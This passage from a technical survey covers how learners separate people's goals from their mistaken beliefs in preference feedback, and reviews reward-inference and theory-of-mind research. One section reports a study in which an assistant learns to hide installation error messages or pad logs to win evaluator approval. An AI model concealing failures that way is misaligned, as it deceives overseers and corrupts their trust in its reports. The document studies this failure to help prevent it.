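The weakness of this rule is that the learner usually assumes the person is right about how the world works. In the treasure example, the learner's model of the grid doesn't wrap around, so if stepping left was the best move, the learner infers a large reward on the left. A robot trained on that reward will keep pushing against the wall. The same method can work well when the person is right. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when a learner treats advantages as rewards, and Marklund and Van Roy prove that this leaves the ranking of policies unchanged if the person's beliefs about the environment are correct.

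Bootstrapped return includes the person's expectation without assuming that it is accurate. The learner can explain the choice of the left path by the high value the person expects from square 1, without changing the reward.

### Why the belief ends up in the value term

A single choice doesn't establish that explanation, since a large reward on square 1 would fit the choice just as well. More comparisons can distinguish the two explanations because the value term applies only where a path ends, while the reward term applies at every step. Suppose one path visits square 1 and returns to square 2, and another visits square 3 and returns to square 2. Both take two steps and end in the same place, so the person's expectations about what follows are the same for both. Someone who only believes in the short cut won't care which path the robot takes, but someone who gets a reward for each step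 spent on square 1 will prefer the first.

Marklund and Van Roy prove a general result from two axioms. The first is that some reward function represents the person's preferences over complete futures. The second is that the person compares two unfinished paths by imagining how each would continue, using the same beliefs about the world for both. Because the person may be unsure what will happen, the exact version uses lotteries, which are probability distributions over infinite sequences of states and actions.

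1. There is a reward function r such that the person finds lottery ℓ at least as good as ℓ′ if and only if the expected discounted reward of ℓ minus that of ℓ′ has a limit of at least 0 as the discount factor approaches 1.
2. There is a policy π and a set of transition probabilities P such that the person finds path h at least as good as h′ if and only if they find the lottery that starts with h and continues according to π and P at least as good as the one that starts with h′. Under π and P, the long-run share of time spent in each state doesn't depend on the starting point.

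If both axioms hold, some pair (r, V) reproduces all the person's comparisons through bootstrapped return. In every such pair, r also represents the person's preferences over complete futures.

P doesn't have to be true. The proof shows why by constructing one such pair:

new reward = r(s, a) − r̄

new value of s = expected total of the new reward from s onwards

Here r̄ is the average reward per step that the person expects in the long run. A false belief can change r̄, but r̄ is subtracted equally from every step, so the change doesn't alter what the person wants. All other effects of the belief go into the value term. To show that no other kind of reward would fit, Marklund and Van Roy compare paths that end in the same state and place each reward between the best and the worst, much as tea was placed between coffee and water in the drinks machine example.

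The condition on long-run shares rules out some ordinary beliefs. For example, the theorem doesn't apply if the person thinks one wrong step drops the robot down a shaft for good, because the starting point then matters forever. The proof also assumes the observer can ask about any sequence of states, including jumps no robot could make.

### How many comparisons, and which ones

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5 × 5 grid. One knew the walls were solid, while the other believed the grid wrapped around and so placed a high value on all the corners. The learner recovered the same goal from each person's choices between short paths. About 15,000 comparisons reduced the root-mean-square error in the estimated rewards to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

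Learning was much slower when the researchers multiplied the value term by 2, 4 or 8, because expectations then had more influence on the choices than rewards did. Making all the paths end on the same square sped up learning, especially when the value term was large.

The simulated people never learned from what they saw. None of the paths went through a wall, so a real person who believed in wrapping would probably have begun to doubt it long before the 15,000th comparison. Marklund and Van Roy suggest extending the model to people who revise their beliefs as they watch.

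An error of 0.1 may also be too large. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a robot that waits a long time, passes through an unpleasant preparatory state with a reward of -1, collects a large reward and starts again. If the large reward is 100 and the average wait is 100 steps, the person gets about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the learner wrongly gives the preparatory state a reward of 5, an error of about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The learner would then calculate that the robot should stay in that state forever, for 5 per step, when the person would actually get -1 per step, the worst possible result.

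They also proved that a learner using partial return can make this mistake in full. If it sees enough comparisons between single steps, it learns the person's value function as though it were the reward function. This is like concluding that Alice likes the taste of vegetables when she chose them over ice cream for her health. Marklund and colleagues think developers may design future systems to separate means from ends, but warn that doing so perfectly may be too difficult.

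Some sets of comparisons can't separate the two terms, however large they are. Suppose both paths in every pair start from the same square, and no action's result depends on chance. The mistaken person, who expects 9 from square 1, will make the same choices as someone who expects 4 from there but gains 5 points on stepping onto it and loses 5 on leaving. If a path ends on square 1, the 5 points gained make up for the lower expectation. If it passes through, the gain and loss cancel out, as they did for the student and the street corner. If both paths start on square 1, both totals fall by 5, so the choice between them stays the same.

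A pair of paths with different starting points can reveal the difference. If one path goes from square 1 to square 2 and the other from square 3 to square 2, the mistaken person is indifferent, but the other person prefers the second path by 5 points. This problem didn't arise in the 5 × 5 simulation because the starting squares varied independently and the reward depended only on the square. But a shared starting point is a natural design, and *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) assumes one.

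### How real people compare paths

Telling a mistaken belief from a different goal also depends on people scoring paths the way the learner assumes. If someone has a false belief and judges each step by how close it comes to the best step, none of the three rules will reliably recover their goal.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether they could get people to follow a chosen rule. Showing people the scores and training them both worked, for partial return and for regret. But when trained people had to apply the rule to a new task, their choices no longer followed it, perhaps because the work was too tiring. Changing only the wording of the question helped for some rules in some settings.

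They left bootstrapped return for later work. The closest rule they studied assumes that people know how the task works, so the experiments don't show whether a learner can separate goals from beliefs when real people are mistaken. They point out that most feedback on language models is about single responses, for which the rules hardly differ. They expect the choice of rule to matter more as models learn longer tasks.

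Pooling answers from several people can also hide a split between them. If half of them believe the treasure grid wraps around and half know it doesn't, about 54% of answers will favour the left path, which looks like near-indifference. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish a lasting split from random answers or a lack of preference. Asking the same person twice reveals a lasting split, and letting people abstain reveals a lack of preference. In the grid example, two answers from one person would agree 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for answers from two different people. But comparing these rates wouldn't show whether the two groups differ in beliefs or goals.

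### When the person sees only part of the path

In the cases so far, the person has seen everything that happened on each path and is unsure only about what comes next. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies people who also have to guess what has already happened.

Suppose a robot brings drinks in lidded mugs. The person thinks there is an 80% chance that the blue mug contains tea and a 30% chance that the red one does, and prefers the blue mug by 2 units. In fact, the blue mug contains coffee and the red one contains tea. A standard learner attributes the preference to the mugs' actual contents and infers that coffee is worth 2 units more than tea. A learner that is given the person's beliefs attributes the preference to the 50-percentage-point difference in the probability of tea and infers that tea is worth 4 units more than coffee.

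In general, a person who sees observation o scores it as

Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

where B(s | o) is the probability they give to the sequence of events s after seeing o, and G(s) is the total reward of that sequence. A standard learner takes this score for G itself, so a system trained on it learns to produce whatever looks good. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, a software assistant can hide the error messages from a failed installation. If the evaluator isn't suspicious enough of a clean log, the assistant learns to hide the errors. In another example, a silent log normally means success, but the evaluator doubts it. The assistant then learns to produce long logs that the evaluator would rather not read.

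Knowing the evaluator's beliefs helps, but may not be enough. If the two mugs look alike, the person gives tea the same probability in each, and their indifference fits any difference in value between the drinks. Lang and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons determine G only up to a constant and any member of

ker B ∩ im Γ

These are the changes to G that average to zero under every belief the person forms (ker B) and that some reward function could produce (im Γ). In the first software example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so the feedback reveals only the average value of the two cases, and a reward for hiding errors can still fit it. In the second example, the evaluator's beliefs leave no such ambiguity.

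In four simulated cases, a learner that knew the beliefs found the best policy in three, while the standard learner found it in none. One of the three successes was luck, since the feedback also fitted other reward functions. When the feedback does determine G, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result.

This learner needs to know the person's beliefs in advance, whereas the bootstrapped-return learner can estimate the value term from the choices. Nobody could write down the probability an evaluator gives to every possible sequence of events, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a belief by a short list of features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. In an early experiment, evaluators sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because on video the hand seemed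 to be holding the ball. A learner with a model of that belief would attribute the approval to grasping the ball.

The feedback is enough to determine the person's goal if weighted sums of the believed features can reproduce the true features of everything that might happen. The lidded mugs meet this condition. The person's probabilities for tea and coffee are (0.8, 0.2) for the blue mug and (0.3, 0.7) for the red one, and 1.4 times the first pair minus 0.4 times the second gives (1, 0), which represents certainty of tea. No weighted sum would give (1, 0) if the mugs looked alike, because the person would then have the same uncertain beliefs about both.

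Lang and Forré also show that the model doesn't have to match the person's own features, as long as it can represent every combination of goal and feedback that the true model allows, and the feedback is enough to determine the goal within that model. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but their work is purely theoretical. Lang and colleagues mention another option, which is to reduce the guessing by combining a few expensive comparisons, in which people see everything, with many cheaper ones in which they see only part.

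## Testing whether the separation worked

Every method described so far gives an answer even when its assumptions are wrong. An observer who concludes that someone wanted tea but was wrong about which cupboard it was in usually can't check this directly. But the observer can try the method on people whose beliefs and goals they already know, find out which assumptions the conclusion depends on, and see whether that conclusion predicts what the person does next.

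### Recovering known beliefs and goals

The simplest way to get known answers is to simulate people. Suppose 1,000 simulated people visit the kitchen, with beliefs and goals in the same proportions as the observer's prior. About 500 open the left-hand cupboard. Of these, 360 want coffee and know where it is, 90 want tea and have the cupboards reversed, and the other 50 slipped. For each of the 500, the observer's best guess is that the person wants coffee and knows where it is. For each person who opens the right-hand cupboard, the best guess is that they want tea and know where it is.

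These guesses are right about the goal 74% of the time and about the belief 80% of the time, but they identify none of the 200 people with a reversed belief. Because most people aren't mistaken, a method can score well overall while missing everyone who is. The observer should therefore count separately how many of the mistaken people the method finds.

Suppose the observer puts out the tin of tea for the 500 people who reached left, before they open the door. About 154 take it, and the best guess about each of them becomes that they want tea and have a reversed belief. This guess correctly identifies 81 of the 90 mistaken tea drinkers in the group, but it is wrong about the other 73 people who took the tin.

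*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) reports a recovery test on simulated pedestrians. Each pedestrian had fixed tastes in 24 destinations and a belief about which ones were open. All 24 were open, so every false belief was that a destination was closed. A neural network had to infer the pedestrian's tastes, beliefs and destination from their earlier routes and part of the current one. The researchers had trained it on 2,040 trips labeled with the right answers.

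The network got 76.1% of the beliefs right. But no pedestrian thought that more than 5 of the 24 places were closed, so always answering "open" would be right at least 79% of the time. The researchers therefore also report F1, which combines the share of false beliefs that the network detected with the share of its detections that were correct. The network scored 33.3%, against 0% for always answering "open", so it had learned a little about false beliefs.

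The simulation also made the task easier than it would be in a real town. The main sign of a false belief was that a pedestrian had stopped going somewhere they used to go. A real person might have stopped because they no longer liked the place, but the simulated pedestrians' tastes never changed.

A test is too easy if all the simulated people match the observer's assumptions, so it helps to include some who don't. If 40% of people mix up the cupboards but the observer assumes 20% do, then after seeing someone open the left door, the observer will be 72% sure that the person wants coffee and has a correct belief about where it is, but will be right only 54% of the time.

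Real people can provide known answers too, if the researcher sets their goals. Jin and colleagues had three people control a character in a simulated flat and told them what to look for, so the researchers knew each person's goal. They could also work out what each person should believe from what the character had seen.

### Changing the prior and the softmax parameter

The next step is to vary the assumptions and see whether the conclusion changes. In the kitchen example, the most debatable assumptions are the 0.2 prior for a reversed belief and the 0.9 probability that people make the choice that suits them, which depends on the softmax parameter β. The table gives the odds that the person wants coffee and has a correct belief, against wanting tea and having a reversed one.

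| Assumptions | Reached left | Reached left, then took the tin | The same, and reached left for a guest's tea yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed belief 0.2, reliability 0.9 | 4:1 | 1:2.3 | 1:20 |
| Reversed belief 0.05 | 19:1 | 2.1:1 | 1:4.3 |
| Reversed belief 0.4 | 1.5:1 | 1:6 | 1:54 |
| Reliability 0.7 | 4:1 | 1.7:1 | 1:1.4 |
| Reversed belief 0.05 and reliability 0.7 | 19:1 | 8.1:1 | 3.5:1 |

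With the reach and the tin alone, the verdict flips if the prior for a reversed belief falls below 10% or reliability falls below 80%. An observer who can't rule out those values hasn't settled the question. With yesterday's errand added, the verdict holds for any prior above about 1.2%, or any reliability above two thirds, if the other assumption stays the same. The last row shows why changing both at once is also worthwhile.

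A verdict can stay the same under different assumptions because the evidence never favored either explanation. In the first column, lowering the reliability to 0.7 leaves the odds at 4:1 only because the reach is equally probable under both explanations. The observer should therefore check that the evidence moved the odds at all. The observer should also vary the prior for the goal, since the housemate reached the opposite verdict just by starting with a different prior.

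### Predicting a choice on which the explanations disagree

An observer who has taken the reach, the tin and the errand into account should give a probability of 0.86 that the person will choose tea from cupboards with glass doors. If the person wants coffee, the probability is 0.1. One choice could be a slip, but if the observer makes this prediction for 50 people with the same history, about 43 should choose tea. If only 25 do, something in the model is wrong, however well it fitted their earlier behaviour.

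The explanations must predict different behavior in the new situation. Predicting which cupboard the person will open tomorrow in the same kitchen, before they have seen inside, doesn't test the separation, because a model in which people simply enjoy opening left-hand doors would also predict this correctly.

Doering and colleagues found a similar problem when they removed the part of their network that estimated beliefs. Its accuracy in predicting people's destinations changed by less than one percentage point. Good predictions of destinations therefore didn't show that the network had estimated people's beliefs correctly.

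A stricter test is to change the estimated belief and measure how the prediction changes. Halfway through a trip, the researchers edited the network's estimate of the pedestrian's beliefs so that the pedestrian's real destination counted as closed. This lowered the predicted probability of going there by an average of only 1.5 percentage points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones. Replacing the estimated tastes had a much bigger effect, shifting 14 to 34 percentage points of probability towards the kind of place the new tastes favoured.

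They then gave the simulated pedestrians the same new beliefs and let them choose again. The network's top prediction matched the new destination only 6% to 9% of the time, compared with about 4% for random guessing among 24 places. When the pedestrians were given new tastes instead, it matched 9% to 22% of the time.

The network did better in one test of this kind. When pedestrians had combinations of false beliefs that were absent from its training data, it correctly predicted their destination halfway through the trip 34% of the time. An identically trained network that could predict destinations without using its estimates of beliefs and tastes was correct 28% of the time. The belief estimates contributed little elsewhere, so the advantage may have come mostly from the taste estimates.

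### Looking for behaviour that no pair explains

The probabilities of the pairs always add up to one, so the calculation gives a most likely pair even when none of them fits. Suppose the person reaches left, sees the coffee, closes the door, opens the right cupboard, sees the tea, and leaves with neither. A coffee drinker would pass up the coffee with probability 0.1 and the tea with probability 0.9, and these probabilities are reversed for a tea drinker. The probability of passing up both is 0.09 in either case, so the odds stay at 4:1.

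If this happens three mornings in a row, its probability is about 1 in 1,400 under both explanations, so the odds between them are still 4:1. The person probably wants a mug or is looking for the biscuits.

To catch this, the observer has to look at the probabilities before rescaling them. They can simulate many people from the model and record how probable each one's behaviour was. If the real person's behaviour is less probable than almost anything the simulated people did, an explanation is missing. The observer can also add "something else" to the list from the start. Suppose this option has a prior of 5%, and someone with another goal leaves empty-handed half the time. After the person leaves empty-handed on three mornings, the probability of "something else" is about 90%.

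Observers often overlook planning errors, in which a person with ordinary beliefs and an ordinary goal makes a bad plan. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, simulated an agent that plans only a few steps ahead. It heads for a small reward nearby and never considers a larger one further away. An observer whose model leaves out short-sighted planning will conclude that the agent prefers the small reward or doesn't know about the large one.

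This behaviour fits the observer's model well, unlike three mornings of leaving empty-handed. Checking for poor fit therefore won't reveal the error, but observing the agent in a new situation might. If the agent takes the large reward when it starts close by, it doesn't prefer the small one. If it has also seen the large reward and still ignores it from a distance, ignorance doesn't explain its choice either, though the walk may just be too long to be worth it.

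### What a wrong assumption costs

No model of a person is exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred goal. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied this with proofs and experiments in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measure the model's error by the KL divergence. This is the logarithm of the ratio of a choice's true probability to its probability under the model, averaged over the choices the person makes. If someone opens the left cupboard 90% of the time and the model assigns that choice a probability of 80%, the divergence is about 0.04. If the model assigns it 10%, the divergence is about 1.76.

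Hong and colleagues first show that when actions can vary continuously, like the pressure on a throttle, they can take any record of behaviour and construct a person who differs from the model as little as we like but whose real reward is very far from the inferred one. They do this by changing the person's probabilities only at the exact actions in the record. Such a person might depart from the model when pressing the throttle to 0.4137 but match it at 0.4136. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, which seems right.

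For better-behaved people, they prove that

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average KL divergence

where c depends on how sharply the probabilities of people's choices respond to the reward. The condition is roughly that if making chocolate more rewarding has won someone over from vanilla, making it more rewarding still won't send them back. This sounds safe, but the researchers give a simple navigation task in which it fails.

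They also bound the divergence caused by false internal dynamics:

average KL divergence ≤ 2 × |A| × R / (1 − γ)² × Δ

Here |A| is the number of actions, R is the largest possible reward, γ is the discount, and Δ is the largest total difference between the probabilities the person expects after an action and those the model assumes. With four actions, a largest reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, a false belief that misplaces half a percentage point of probability gives a limit of 8, far more than the 1.76 for expecting the person at the wrong door. The limit shrinks as the false belief does, but it is too loose to show that the error in any particular case is small.

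In one experiment, a simulated person crossed a grid where 30% of moves went in an unintended direction, but thought this happened less often. The person therefore passed up a safe, modest reward to try for a distant one. An observer who assumed that the person knew the real odds misjudged the value of the distant reward, and the error grew gradually as the person's belief moved further from the truth. The same was true in Lunar Lander when simulated players were wrong about the power of the controls.

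Hong and colleagues also collected landings from 10 people and trained a program to imitate them. As they changed the observer's model of the player step by step from near-perfect play towards this imitation, the inferred goal became steadily more accurate.

This is reassuring for an observer whose model is slightly off, but it doesn't apply to the two cupboards. The researchers assume that enough data would identify the reward, and in their experiments the only unknown was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad. Assuming that a mistaken tea drinker knows where the tea is would also be a large error. The observer would predict the wrong door nine times out of ten and infer the opposite goal.

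An observer also can't tell from an average trend which errors are harmless. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) derive necessary and sufficient conditions for how far a person's behaviour can depart from each of three standard models, including perfect choice and the softmax rule, before the inferred reward becomes faulty. They also point out that how much a wrong reward matters depends on its purpose. A wrong reward is acceptable to someone who only wants a machine to copy a person's behaviour, provided it helps the machine copy well, but not to someone who wants to know what the person was after.

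#### Learning the bias from data

If assuming the wrong bias can cause serious errors, we might hope to learn both people's biases and their rewards from their behaviour. Shah and colleagues tried this. One of their examples is a student who starts writing a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. An observer who explains this as a weakness for short-term pleasure may infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night. An AI system acting on that inference might delete the paper so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

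We can't learn both a person's goal and how they plan from their behaviour without further assumptions. For any goal, there is a way of planning that ignores it and produces exactly the behaviour we saw. A person who pursues a goal perfectly also behaves just like one who wants the exact opposite but plans so badly that they always get the worst result by their own standards.

Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person plans fairly well or that the observer knows the person's reward in some of the tasks, as with the guest's errand. They trained a neural network to learn how the simulated person planned and used it to infer the person's rewards.

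Learning how the person plans could give better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But a neural network only approximates planning, and its errors outweighed this benefit, even when the observer knew some of the rewards. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person did better. In 2019, Shah and colleagues expected their approach to improve as neural planners did. Until then, they recommended combining data with what we already know about human biases.

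### How automated systems do on known answers

MMToM-QA, the test by Jin and colleagues in which simulated people look for things at home, has 600 questions of seven types. Each question has two possible answers, one clearly more likely than the other. Three of the types are about what the person believes, given what they want, and the other four are about what the person wants.

One of these four is about the goals of a person who has a false belief. In one example, Mark is walking towards a kitchen cabinet that contains a water glass. The question is whether, given that he doesn't think there is a water glass inside, he has been trying to get a water glass or a cupcake. The right answer is the cupcake.

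The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The two language models on the right had only a written description, while the others also had the video.

| What the question asks | People | GPT-4V | Scalable Bayesian planner | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief, when it is true | 95.8 | 94.0 | 92.1 | 92.0 | 83.1 |
| Belief, when it is false | 96.7 | 13.0 | 76.0 | 50.2 | 47.6 |
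| Belief about a container passed earlier | 100 | 59.0 | 93.0 | 72.4 | 62.3 |
| Goal, when the belief is true | 90.0 | 56.0 | 73.4 | 68.3 | 64.0 |
| Goal, when the belief is false | 91.7 | 26.7 | 80.0 | 44.0 | 38.6 |
| Goal, after opening a container and taking nothing | 83.3 | 4.0 | 75.5 | 45.0 | 38.7 |
| Goal, judged from where the person is heading | 88.9 | 52.0 | 78.7 | 48.2 | 46.0 |
| All | 93.0 | 44.0 | 81.3 | 61.5 | 55.6 |

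GPT-4V, a 2023 model, did almost as well as people when the belief was true but scored far below chance when it was false. It seems to have answered with what was in the container. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did better on false beliefs but still scored close to chance. Both came out in early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

The Bayesian planner comes from *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*. It uses a large language model to estimate how probable each action is under each belief and goal, and a small one to correct those estimates. The small model was trained on videos from the same household simulator that produced the test. When the question was about the person's goal after they had taken nothing from a container, the large model scored 21% without the corrections and about 76% with them. When the question was about the goal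 of a person with a false belief, the corrections made little difference (79% against 80%).

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to decide which variables matter, propose possible beliefs and goals, and estimate the probabilities. On MMToM-QA, it got 88.7% of the belief questions and 62.3% of the goal questions right. GPT-4o, the language model it was built on, got 55.7% and 32.3% by itself.

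AutoToM was also tested on BigToM, a set of short stories. In one story, a florist wants to make a bouquet of fresh roses. A monkey nibbles the roses in her shop, and she uses them anyway. The system has to infer that she thinks they are fresh. On questions about inferring a belief from an action, AutoToM was right 73.0% of the time when the belief was true and 78.5% when it was false. Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 70.0% and 68.5%.

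A method that prompts GPT-4o to take the character's perspective scored 25% on the same questions when the belief was true and 75% when it was false. A system that answered "false belief" three times out of four, whatever the story, would get the same scores. A test using only false beliefs would have made the method look fairly good.

### Whether the tests require joint inference

Jin and colleagues' questions ask about a person's belief given their goal, or about the goal given the belief. Telling the observer one of these removes most of the difficulty of inferring both, although Jin and colleagues say that the questions require a joint inference. For example, when a question states that Charles wants a salmon, the observer only has to work out what he thinks is in the fridge.

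A program could also answer some of the questions correctly by following simple rules. When Mark doesn't think there is a water glass in the cabinet, the right answer is the other object. The same rule works for every question of this type, so a program could get full marks on them without watching him. Similarly, whenever someone is about to open a container, the right answer is that they think the thing they want is inside, whether or not it is. The language models' low scores suggest that they weren't using these rules, but a high score wouldn't prove that a system had inferred a belief and a goal together.

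The other goal questions don't state the person's belief, so a system has to keep track of what the person has seen, but it is still scored only on the goal. The test by Doering and colleagues comes closer to checking the separation, because their network has to estimate both tastes and beliefs from the same routes, and they score each one. But the network learned from labelled examples, and they don't claim that anyone could identify both from behaviour alone.

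None of these results shows whether a system is uncertain when the evidence fits a mistaken belief and a different goal equally well. Every question in MMToM-QA has a clearly better answer, and a system that is 51% sure of it gets the same score as one that is 99% sure. Doering and colleagues leave checking their network's confidence to future work.

AutoToM may even discourage honest doubt. It scores each candidate model by

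−(uncertainty of the answer) − 0.02 × (number of mental variables)

and keeps adding variables or earlier events until the score is high enough or nothing improves it. In the florist's story this worked well. The system started at 50% and rose to 97% once it took her actions into account. But when the evidence really is balanced, 50% is the right answer, and the method will prefer any model that sounds more certain.

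A better test would include cases like the two cupboards and ask for the probability of each of the four pairs. We could score each answer by −log₂(the probability given to the true pair), where lower is better. After the left door opens, an observer who reports 0.72, 0.18, 0.08 and 0.02 will score 1.19 bits on average. An observer who gives 97% to coffee with a correct belief and 1% to each of the other pairs will score 1.89. Both name the right pair 72% of the time, so a multiple-choice test would give them the same mark.
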